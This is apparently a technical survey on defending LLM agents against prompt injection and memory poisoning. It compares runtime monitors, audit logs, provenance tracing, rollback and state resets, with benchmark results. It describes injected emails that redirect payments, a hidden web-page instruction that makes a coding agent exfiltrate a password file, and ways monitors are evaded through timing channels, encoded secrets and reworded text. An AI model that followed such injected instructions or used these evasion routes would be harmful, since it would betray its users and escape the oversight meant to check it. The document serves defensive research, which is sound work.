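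Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks file and network operations from outside. Its policy can release, block or defer each operation. Here, it defers the script and lets the agent continue on a temporary copy of the files. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks the attempt. A separate decision-maker, either a person or a model, then sees what happened and discards the script. Kairos doesn't require the agent's cooperation, so it also works with closed commercial agents.

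Kairos can also hold a request that changes something elsewhere and give the agent a stand-in reply. It can't postpone a request whose real answer the agent needs, such as one to fetch a page, so it decides whether to allow that request before sending it. Kairos also can't erase what the agent remembers, so if it discards an action, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise assume the action took place.

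To judge a payment's recipient, Kairos keeps a set *T* of values that have arrived from trusted sources:

```
T = T ∪ {v}   if v arrives from a trusted source
T = T         for everything else, including all the agent's output
```

Kairos initializes *T* with values that the policy supplies and, if the policy marks the user's request as trusted, values from that request. Kairos defers if a recipient is not in *T*. A hijacked agent can't make an account number trusted by writing it into a file and reading it back, unless the builder has wrongly marked that file as a trusted source.

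Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which means that nothing leaves the virtual machine until Kairos releases it, from authorization, which means that Kairos releases only the right actions. Confinement holds even for a fully hostile agent if the virtual machine has no unmonitored exits, the host and monitor work correctly, and the model provider doesn't help the attacker. Authorization depends on weaker evidence because Kairos recognises values by matching text, and an agent could hide a secret by encoding it.

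With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused everything the policy would defer completed only 42.7%. AutoDojo's attacker, which rewrites its injections to get past the defence, succeeded in 8.8% of its attacks. Most of these successes came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, the same situation that weakens Sapien's deferred policies.

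AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the researchers ran these tests without the virtual machine and converted each tool call into an event for Kairos. The results support Kairos's decision rules but don't show how well it would evaluate raw file and network operations, whose purpose is harder to infer than a tool call's.

### OpenAgentFlow: one record for several agents

A monitor attached to one agent may miss a leak that passes through several. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks normal for the agent that takes it.

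OpenAgentFlow converts every agent's clicks, tool calls and other actions into one format, and a shared monitor checks them before they take effect. The monitor records sensitive values when a tool returns them or a screen displays them. If a phone number from the contacts app later appears in another agent's email, the monitor recognises it. An agent's own statement about where a value came from doesn't count as evidence. The monitor was correct in 19 of 20 tests of this rule, which included forged and missing statements of origin.

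OpenAgentFlow was right in 282 of the 300 test cases that Chen and colleagues built. It blocked 95.35% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 7.81% of the harmless actions. AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor, was right in 279 cases when the researchers gave it the session's history, so the history itself seems to matter more than how OpenAgentFlow organises it.

On 1,220 cases from AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow's accuracy was 97.62%, but it sent 41% of the actions to a language model for the final decision. Those actions included nearly all the unsafe ones, so the result depends heavily on that model's judgment. When the same model judged every action directly, its accuracy was 91.48%. In live tests on Android, OpenAgentFlow blocked only 82.5% of attacks.

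It misses sensitive values that an agent has disguised or substantially rewritten. It also keeps its observations for only one session, so it couldn't connect Thursday's message to Monday's mail unless the memory store kept its own record.

| System | What the monitor sees | What it remembers | What the builder has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | Tool calls and results | Position in the policy and earlier results | The policy generator, tool descriptions and harness |
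| Tether | System calls and network requests | Labels on files and on the agent's context | The operating system, the tracing and the translation into actions |
| Kairos | File and network operations leaving a virtual machine | Values from trusted and sensitive sources, and actions on hold | The virtual machine, host, monitor and model provider |
| OpenAgentFlow | Actions from every connected agent | Sensitive values seen during the session | The connections to every app and tool |

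### What still gets through

A monitor enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. One policy generated by Sapien required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database said "London Luxury", which blocked legitimate work. Another specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. On AgentDojo, Sapien denied a call in 20 tasks, and 11 of those tasks failed, often because there was no other way to complete them.

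A vague request produces a policy that allows too much. If Maya writes "reply to Bob" and her inbox contains mail from two Bobs, Sapien allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. It could ask her which Bob she means before writing the policy, but the published version doesn't. If she names the wrong file to delete, Sapien allows the deletion because it matches her request. A separate confirmation step for large payments and deletions would catch some of these mistakes.

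Tether can't detect malicious code that an agent writes into a file it may edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required someone or something to judge the content. None of the four systems can make an agent finish its work, so an injection that makes it give up still succeeds.

Each monitor also misses some activity. A hijacked agent under Sapien can signal through the timing or order of permitted calls. Tether can't follow data through databases or background programs, although it can block access to both. It can decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests. OpenAgentFlow can't observe anything an app does outside the connections that the builder has added. Kairos allows all traffic to the model provider, so any secret the agent includes in a model call reaches the provider.

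## Recording, replaying and repairing the state

Some harmful actions will get past every monitor, and others will look harmless until weeks later. The operator then has to work out what happened and repair as much of the damage as possible. Both jobs depend on what the harness recorded at the time.

### What the record of a step holds

An auditor should be able to rebuild any step of a run without relying on the agent's own account of it. For each step, the harness has to save the following:

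| Part of the record | What it includes | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | The exact text in order, with the system prompt and tool descriptions | Everything that could have influenced the call |
| Model and settings | Model version, sampling settings, harness version | Whether an update changed the agent's behavior |
| Model output | The full reply, any tool requests, and any reasoning the provider returns | What the model requested |
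| Tool results | Each response as it arrived, including errors | What the agent learned from outside |
| Memory reads and writes | Search queries, the entries they returned, new entries and their parents | Where a note came from and where it went |
| Labels | The labels on every message, argument and entry at that moment | What the monitor knew |
| Policy decisions | The policy version, the values it tested, the result and any user approval | Why a call went ahead |

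Ding and colleagues would add several fields to each stored item, including who authorised it to influence actions, which users and tasks may use it, and which actions relied on it. An auditor could use the last field to trace a bad item to the decisions it affected. They would also number each version of the agent's permissions, so that an auditor can tell whether a permission was still valid when the agent acted.

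The harness has to store the model's output because running the model again may not reproduce it. Models usually choose each token partly at random. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with that randomness turned off, rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the text. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

An auditor can therefore replay a run in two ways. In a playback, a program feeds the stored model outputs and tool results through the harness without calling the model or any tool. This shows what the harness did at each step. If the final notes differ from those of the original run, something changed the notes without the harness recording it. In a rerun, the auditor calls the model again, usually with part of the input changed. This shows what the model tends to do, but it can't replace a missing output.

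### Logs, checkpoints and hash chains

The conversation grows with every step, so saving each full input means saving the same text many times. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens. The inputs together contain about 10 million tokens, while the changes alone come to 100,000:

```
full inputs:    500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10,050,000
changes only:   500 × 200 = 100,000
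```

A program can rebuild the input at step 150 by applying the first 150 changes in order, including those where the harness summarized or removed text. Checkpoints, full copies of the state at one step, shorten this work. Saving the full input every 20 steps adds 550,000 tokens, but a program then never has to apply more than 19 changes to rebuild the input at any step.

A checkpoint is useful for repair only if it covers every store in the inventory. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists recent systems that save different parts of an agent's state. For example, DeltaBox restores files and running processes, while AgentRewind saves the agent's context and its environment. Restoring only Maya's conversation from a checkpoint would leave a false note in her notes file.

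The log itself should be append-only, so the harness adds any correction as a new record. To make later tampering visible, the harness can link the records with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same code. Each hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)
```

If someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches, and hiding the change requires recomputing that hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so the harness should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor the log's owner can change. The chain still can't show that a record was accurate when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything.

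### What current systems leave out

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do. It doesn't mention signatures or any other protection against later changes in its descriptions of the observability systems it compares. It also finds that tools outside the memory system supply most of the available history of memories, and that this history ends with the session. MemLineage and NeuroTaint, described below, are exceptions that save this history for later sessions.

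There is also no agreed way to measure how complete a record is, because whatever is missing was never recorded. Wang and colleagues suggest running the agent in a reference harness that records everything, then comparing the original record with the full one.

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving state, 88 with auditing it and only 27 with rolling it back. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. They also ran a small test with nine kinds of trouble, such as a restart, a revoked permission or a request to delete something. Together these created 15 duties for the memory system:

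| Memory system | Duties met |
|---|---|
| A reference program that follows the test's rules directly | 15 of 15 |
| Three systems that store the original text | 7 of 15 each |
| A copy of Mem0's method, which extracts short facts from text | 4 of 15 |
| Mem0 itself, a widely used memory package | 3 of 15 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 |

The systems that store text could often tell whether the user had deleted something, but they failed at tasks that need a separate record, such as reporting the current permissions or logging a rollback. Mem0 did worse because its fact extraction removed information about permissions, deletions and trust. Using larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, didn't help. The same researchers designed the test and the reference program, and they didn't check whether adding the missing fields to Mem0 would close the gap, so the result applies to these configurations,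 not to memory systems in general.

### What was in the context and what influenced the action

Even a complete record doesn't show which texts in the context affected what the agent did. To find out, an auditor has to ask whether the agent would have acted differently without a given text. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, because the model may cite a passage it didn't use.

The auditor can rerun the call with one text removed and compare the actions, as in the earlier test of Thursday's note. This can take many model calls, such as 800 if the context holds 40 texts and each needs 20 reruns. Removing one text at a time also fails when two texts contain the same instruction, because either is enough to cause the action. The auditor then has to remove both together.

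Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. The stranger's email about new bank details could cause a payment without justifying it. Recording both helps the auditor find the cause of a bad action and judge whether the agent had grounds for it.

### NeuroTaint's provenance graph

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which automates the search for influence after a run. The builder lists the sources that may contain an attacker's text, such as incoming mail, and the sinks, which are tools that can cause harm, such as one that sends messages. NeuroTaint then turns the agent's log into a provenance graph, where each node is a tool call and each edge shows that data from one call reached another.

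When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores labels for the note's sources with it. NeuroTaint also saves the graph at the end of each session and loads it at the start of the next. A path can therefore run from Monday's email through the notes file to Thursday's message.

For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint takes every source with a path to that call and first looks for direct influence, where the source's content appears in the call's arguments:

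1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It looks for shared wording. By default, the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts must be at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, using vectors from a small language model.
4. It repeats that comparison with separate passages of the source, so that one harmful sentence doesn't disappear in a long page.

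If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for indirect influence, where a source changes which action the agent takes but its words don't appear in the arguments. It replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it could miss an instruction that appears in two sources.

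Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, a source actually influenced a sink.

| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Found across sessions or agents, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Indirect influences found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| False alarms in the 200 other scenarios | 16 | 106 |
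| F1, a combined score for missing few influences and raising few false alarms | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Of the 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios where the agent's output merely covered the same topic as the source. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every scenario of that kind. If Maya dictated a message about a supplier while a stranger's email about the same supplier was in the context, NeuroTaint might well flag the message as influenced by the email. Most of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times.

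The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. The tested version flagged nothing on four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Costa and colleagues' published design labels every call after the model has read untrusted text, so it shouldn't miss indirect influence within a run. It is also meant to block risky calls, so it treats possible influence as real. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of influence, the two systems scored almost the same.

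The main results also come from a fairly weak agent model, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found 54.7% of the influences in the benchmark, partly because that model refused some attacks before they reached a sink. Cai and colleagues don't cover text hidden in lookalike characters, so NeuroTaint may miss implicit memory hidden this way.

The audit took 0.25 seconds per run on average, so an operator could check every run and have a second model review only the flagged cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each of the 203 flagged cases was unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real influences.

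### A second record outside the agent's software

NeuroTaint relies on logs written by the agent's own software, which miss much of what scripts do and which an agent might alter. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a way to record the run from outside. AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It collects two streams of events:

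- **Model traffic:** AgentSight reads requests and replies inside the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption.
- **System activity:** The kernel reports the processes that the agent and its scripts start, the files they open and the network connections they make.

To link a model's reply to later system activity, AgentSight checks whether the agent or one of its scripts started the process, whether the activity came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a filename, web address or command from the reply appears in the activity. These clues make a link likely but don't prove it. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model recognized the attack from the merged record.

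The researchers timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without AgentSight. AgentSight slowed exploring a code repository by 3.4%, writing code by 4.9% and compiling by 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. The researchers ran each task only three times per setting, so chance may explain part of these small differences.

An auditor can compare this record with the harness's log. A file change with no matching tool call points to something the harness missed, while a logged command with no matching system activity suggests the log is wrong. The captured traffic also provides a second copy of each model input. AgentSight can't observe what happens on the provider's servers or inside remote tools. An agent with administrator rights could stop the tracing, so the machine should send events elsewhere as they occur.

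### Repairing a false note

Suppose Maya approved the payment to account 4471 without checking, and the real supplier is now asking for its money. The operator first suspends the assistant's outgoing tools so that it can't use the false note again. The payment record shows that the account number came from a note, and the note's parents include the stranger's email. The operator then follows the links forward from the email to find everything derived from it:

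| Item | Origin | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Note giving account 4471 | The email | Remove it from the active notes |
| Summary of supplier contacts | The note and Maya's own instructions | Write it again without the note |
| Search index entries | The note and the summary | Delete them and rebuild the index |
| Note about Maya's meeting times | A session that had loaded the false note | Label it untrusted until someone checks it |
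| Contact list in Priya's assistant | The summary | Repeat the search in that assistant's records |

If the harness treats everything in the context as a parent, this list will include harmless items such as the meeting times. A missing link is more serious, because the item it should have led to will be left off the list and the agent will keep using it. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that first withdraws every derived item, then restores each one only after checking it and confirming that everything it depends on is valid.

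If there are too many items to repair one by one, the operator can go back to a checkpoint:

1. Restore the last checkpoint from before the assistant saved the false note.
2. Apply the later memory changes from the log, leaving out those on the list. This requires no model calls.
3. Rerun only the steps that produced useful items on the list, with corrected inputs and no access to outgoing tools.
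4. Search every store for "4471", then ask the assistant to prepare the payment again without sending it.

The operator should keep the false note and the email in the audit log, where the agent can't retrieve them.

### Effects that a rollback can't undo

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint from before a payment doesn't reverse the payment, and the restored agent has no record of making it. In their ACRFence experiments, Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before it made a payment. The agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without a restore. The simulated bank rejected repeated reference numbers, but the agent generated a new number each time. The test used only one model, although the researchers also found reports of repeated calls or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

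Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In both trials, the restored agent reused an old approval because the server checked only its signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

The proposed remedy, which the researchers haven't built yet, is to record outside effects in a log that survives the restore. If the agent repeated an earlier request, it would receive the saved response and the tool wouldn't run. If it changed something important, such as the recipient, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the run. Another model would compare the requests. A builder can prevent some duplicates more simply by having the harness create one reference number for each payment Maya requests and store it outside the checkpoint.

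Ding and colleagues distinguish restoring the agent's own records from compensating for a half-finished task and from reversing something that has already happened outside. Their count of 27 works on rollback combines all three, and the last is the rarest. Often the operator can only limit the damage:

| Outside effect | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | Ask the bank to recover it, which may fail |
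| Message to the wrong person | Send a correction, although the person may already have acted on it |
| Leaked password | Replace it and check whether anyone has used it |
| Leaked personal data or trade secret | Ask the recipient to delete it, with no way to be sure they have |
| File deleted from another company's server | Ask whether the company has a backup |

Only blocking or holding the action beforehand reliably prevents such losses.

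### Keeping records and deleting personal data

The records needed for repair also contain other people's mail, bank details and medical appointments. European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many cases. Ding and colleagues point out that an append-only log conflicts with this right, because its entries can't be changed or deleted.

A builder can ease the conflict by storing the text separately. The log then holds only each item's identifier, labels, links and a hash of its text combined with a random number. When someone requests deletion, the operator erases the text and the random number, and the hash chain remains intact. If the hash covered only the text, anyone with the log could recover a short text, such as an account number, by hashing every possibility. The operator can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy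 that key when the person requests deletion. The remaining entries may still count as personal data if, for instance, they show that a named person wrote to Maya on a certain day.

When operators delete data, they also have to remove it from summaries, search vectors, cached prompts and checkpoints. The links that help an operator trace a false note also help find these copies. Logging only what changes at each step makes deletion easier too. If the assistant reads an email at step 10 of a 200-step run, a log of full inputs may hold 190 copies of it, while a log of changes holds one. The operator also has to keep a list of deleted items outside the checkpoints and apply it after every restore, or the data will come back.

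After a deletion, an auditor can still see that an item existed, how the harness labeled it and what the agent derived from it, but nobody can replay the steps that used its text. Deleting all text after 30 days would therefore prevent an investigation of a planted note that took effect on day 40. Where the law allows, the operator can avoid this by keeping a note's sources while the note is active and for long enough afterward to discover a bad action.

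## Deciding how much freedom to trade for auditability

Someone has to label, audit and perhaps repair every item an agent keeps, so a builder can save work by letting the agent keep less. At the strictest setting, the harness erases everything after each small task and starts the next one from the same saved copy.

### Erasing state after every task

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, argued for this design years before language models could act as agents. He imagined a time when AI systems can improve AI systems and nobody can tell what they contain, but people use them widely because the rewards are so large. He proposed controlling what information enters such a system and what stays in it. The system would learn only from a chosen and audited body of knowledge. It would start each task from the same fixed state, use its assigned computing resources, deliver an answer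 and stop. A task might reveal a lot about the outside world, but the reset would keep that knowledge from building up across tasks.

Drexler also saw keeping a system unchanged between tasks as good engineering practice, since the system then behaves consistently and is easier to debug. He did allow a narrow kind of learning. In his example of an engineering system, a curator stores finished designs in a catalogue if they are new and perform well, and the system can look them up in later tasks.

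*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole. It describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services. In this picture, agents are one product among many, and progress doesn't depend on them. Limiting the resources and information that cross a service's boundary constrains what the service can do, even if its inner workings stay opaque.

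With resets, Maya's assistant would lose Monday's notes as soon as it summarized her mail, and Thursday's task would start without the stranger's rule. A small catalogue could hold what is worth keeping, such as supplier account numbers the finance department confirmed. That catalogue is explicit state and still needs a write gate, but it is much easier to check than months of notes. The reset also has to cover every channel in the inventory, including the working folder.

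### Why people build memory anyway

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) expects economic pressure to defeat designs like this. He compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who keeps old skills but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But even data entry goes better when the worker learns which errors recur, and longer instructions never cover every case. An agent that can't remember a solution has to work it out again, which adds expense, and it may fail the next time. On long projects, it may lose track of which parts it has finished.

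When Herd wrote this in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Anthropic's memory tool now offers a simple form of self-directed learning by letting a model choose what to write to its files.

Herd also argues that memory can change how an agent applies its values. If an agent concludes that AI systems are a type of person and saves that conclusion, its training to be helpful and harmless to people would then apply to AI systems too. He thinks it would be hard to prevent this kind of learning without also preventing useful learning. His evidence is anecdotal, mostly reports of chatbots that claim to be self-aware and groups of models that drift toward extreme statements, and he calls for experiments. If the memory is text, a reviewer can at least find and delete the saved conclusion, which isn't possible with opaque memory.

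### What forgetting does not prevent

A reset limits how long bad input can affect an agent, but not what the agent does in the meantime. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, every successful injection worked within a single task, so erasing the state afterward would have prevented none of them.

Drexler warned that these techniques can't ensure safety, because someone could combine safe specialists into a dangerous system. On a smaller scale, a user can split a harmful job into steps that look harmless, and an agent that forgets each step can't connect them. For example, the user might ask the agent in separate requests to find the files that contain database passwords, export a table of users, and upload a file anonymously.

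A small experiment posted on an online forum tested whether a record of earlier steps helps agents refuse harmful jobs. It used ten harmful and ten harmless jobs, each split into three steps. One agent handled every step without context. The other received a short summary of the previous step, with the user's stated aim, the aim the agent had inferred and a risk score from 0 to 2. With the summary, GPT-4o refused 10% more of the harmful requests, presumably one job out of ten. GPT-5.2 refused earlier in 20% of cases, but it would have eventually refused those jobs without it. Neither model did worse on the harmless jobs.

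There were only ten harmful jobs, assembled by hand, so the improvement could easily be chance. The idea is still useful to builders because the record can be kept outside the agent's memory. A monitor can keep the history of a user's requests while the agent starts fresh each time.

### Tasks an agent can do without reading the results

If the agent does keep its state, the builder can restrict what it reads instead. How much this costs depends on how many of its tasks are data-independent, so that one fixed sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Costa and colleagues define this over a set *D* of possible starting datastores, where Solutions(*d*) contains every sequence that solves the task from datastore *d*:

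```
data-independent:   ⋂ Solutions(d) ≠ ∅    (over all d in D)
data-dependent:     ⋂ Solutions(d) = ∅
```

If Maya asks her assistant to send a contract to her manager, the assistant can pass the file along in a variable, as with her emails. Nothing in the contract can change the recipient, but the assistant also won't notice if the file is empty.

In one data-dependent travel request from AgentDojo, the user wants to book a particular hotel if its rating is above 4. No fixed sequence of actions works for every rating, so an agent that can't read its tool results has to stop and tell the user. FIDES asked its quarantined model three questions and looked at only one answer, "true", before booking. It also gave the user a summary of the reviews that the planning model never read. A dishonest review could still have changed the one answer it looked at.

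A result can reveal information even when its contents are hidden. In another AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. A planner that could only pass variables fetched every channel and added Alice to the one that returned an empty list, without reading any messages. Anyone able to post in those channels could have influenced the choice.

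Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand:

| Type of work | Fixed sequence, no reading needed | Fixed sequence, with a quarantined model to process text | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Chat | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of the tasks are data-dependent. If real requests resemble these tasks, an office assistant could do nearly all its work from fixed sequences.

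### What the restrictions cost FIDES

The next table averages the completion rates that Costa and colleagues report for the four types of work, weighting each type equally. None of these runs included an attack.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| Variables only | 46.5% | 45.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
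| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. With checks off, FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner because the model had to work with hidden data. The 6.3% loss reported in the paper's summary is for o1, and the loss with GPT-4o was 23.7 points.

The causes of the losses also differed between the models. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and it lost only another 10.6 points when the checks were turned on. The o1 model lost little from handling variables but 16.8 points from the checks. Many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to stop. Better models should therefore reduce the losses from handling variables more than the losses from the checks.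 Both models are now old, so current models may already handle variables better than o1 did.

The variables-only planner did much worse with o1 than with GPT-4o, the weaker model. Costa and colleagues don't explain this, but GPT-4o completed some tasks by guessing. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it gave the amount of the only transaction dated January 1. Perhaps o1 more often followed the instruction to stop when it needed hidden data.

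On travel tasks, the ordinary planner beat FIDES even with policy checks on, 73% to 41% with GPT-4o and 75% to 68% with o1. The policy lets many travel tools run on untrusted input as long as they don't leak anything, so it rarely blocked them. Hiding data isn't worthwhile when the policy would have allowed the action anyway.

### Which comparisons with CaMeL are fair

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of how defences combine, reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks. This figure isn't comparable with the 50% and 61% for FIDES. AgentDojo provides no labels, so researchers have to choose their own, along with their own policies and models.

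It also matters whether the policy checks were on. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that enabling them halved CaMeL's completion rate on banking tasks. Its own agent, which always has checks on, did about as well on those tasks as CaMeL without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These results cover only one of the four types of work.

Comparing two policies is fairer when both run in the same system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) did this with a policy engine named FORGE. Agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each value came from. With a simple filter that removes unneeded tools, they completed 83.7%. The 33.2% comes from running FIDES's policy in another system, so it doesn't show how well the FIDES planner works.

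Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison with an undefended agent. A protected agent typically gets no credit for a task if it would have needed a person's approval, while an undefended agent can do anything without asking. Real products don't work like that. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read on its own but asks the user before making other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose two measures:

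```
TCR@k     = share of tasks completed with at most k approvals each
HITL load = total approvals needed across all completed tasks
```

TCR stands for task completion rate and HITL for "human in the loop". By this standard, the 8-point and 16-point gains are fair comparisons, because neither planner could ask for approval. The 6.3-point loss fairly measures the burden of working with variables. Comparing FIDES's 50.0% with the undefended planner's 84.3% isn't fair, because the higher figure holds only if a person would approve every action.

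On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Prudentia, which gives the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It also completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did.

Limiting actions usually reduces task completion less than hiding data does. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call, lowered completion from 79.4% to 76.3% and attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Sapien also reduced completion only slightly, but TACIT completed far fewer office tasks than CaMeL when TACIT hid the user's mail.

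### Costs that completion rates leave out

Restrictions also make successful runs more expensive. *SPIDES* (2026) adapts FIDES's approach to agents that use a web browser. Running the agents with this protection cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. The agents also requested hidden values one to three times per task on average. After they read those values, their protection depended on the policy checks.

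Fixing the plan in advance becomes harder in open environments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, because the planner had to allow for many possible states of the screen.

*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how locking down the machine affects coding agents. Under a strict policy based on US government standards, the median cost of a run roughly tripled on two closely studied tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Across a larger set, costs rose by 14% on average for tasks whose standard solution still worked under the policy, and were 2.59 times as high for the rest. A builder can run known solutions under a proposed policy to find the expensive tasks before any agent starts work.

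### Passing on only the labels that matter

Much of the loss comes from giving every output the combined label of everything the model read. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that avoids this. It looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those messages alone, so that the new answer carries only their labels.

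In the earlier example, Alex's agent had read Priya's sales figures and needed approval to tell Marco that Alex was away on Friday. If the method dropped Priya's mail and the model rewrote the reply, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply without approval. The reply couldn't contain the sales figures, because the model wouldn't have received them when rewriting it. A weaker information flow would remain, because the system looks at all the messages to decide which to drop, and an attacker's text could influence that choice. The method also needs extra model calls.

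RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, estimates which texts influenced a tool call, using either the model's attention (a measure of how heavily it drew on each part of its input) or a second model's judgment. When a call fails the policy, RTBAS can ask the user to approve it. Estimating influence saves many approvals, but it makes the label only as reliable as the estimate.

*GIF* (2026) criticizes such screening because it can miss influence that accumulates through memory, tools and messages between agents. Its own method, Geometric Information Flow, calculates how much the model's output would respond to a small change in each part of its input. It then treats the model as a noisy channel and calculates how much information could pass through. For a single number with Gaussian noise, the textbook formula is:

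```
capacity = ½ log₂(1 + s²P/N) bits
```

Here *s* is the sensitivity of the output, *P* is the variance of the input and *N* is the variance of the noise. If *s* is zero, no information passes, so the harness can drop the label. If *s*²*P* is three times *N*, the capacity is 1 bit.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the text the model read, but an attacker can replace a whole sentence. Low sensitivity to an instruction doesn't prove that removing it would change nothing, because a clear instruction may have the same effect after slight rewording. The calculation also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

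*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes precise labeling of a model's outputs as an open problem. It suggests labels that record how much a source influenced an output, or removal tests like those an auditor can run. Both approaches require someone to decide how much influence to allow.

Errors matter more when the agent saves the result, because it stays in memory for every later task. If a method wrongly cleared 1 in 100 untrusted notes, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of 50 such notes ended up trusted. Estimates of influence are therefore easier to justify for a temporary answer than for a lasting note.

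### Asking the user

A person can approve an action that no rule could safely allow. But Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve without reading, and give attackers a chance to deceive them. HITL load only counts interruptions, so a low number doesn't show that users would read the requests carefully enough to catch an attack.

Prudentia can reduce the number of requests by planning ahead. Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterward, which helps it decide whether endorsement is worth a request. Kolluri and colleagues didn't offer a similar one-time approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so Prudentia asks about each one separately.

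*SPA* checks a complete plan against labels carried over from earlier requests before running any of it, so the user can learn about a problem at the start rather than partway through the work. If the final answer contains something the policy doesn't allow on screen, SPA hides that part and shows the rest.

Every exception should leave a record. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that when FIDES lets a yes-or-no answer through, an auditor can't tell from the run whether it was an intended exception or a leak. The paper's own language requires an explicit `endorse` command, and its proofs show that marking data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. The paper also found that CaMeL can leak one bit each time a policy check blocks a program and the system tries again, so the harness should limit retries.

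### Choosing a setting

A reasonable default depends first on what the agent needs from untrusted text and whether anyone could undo the harm:

| What the agent needs from untrusted text | If someone can undo the harm | If nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it only passes the text on | Keep the text in a variable | Also require trusted recipients and other important arguments |
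| A yes or no, or a choice from a list | Use a quarantined model with fixed answers | Also have the user approve the exact action |
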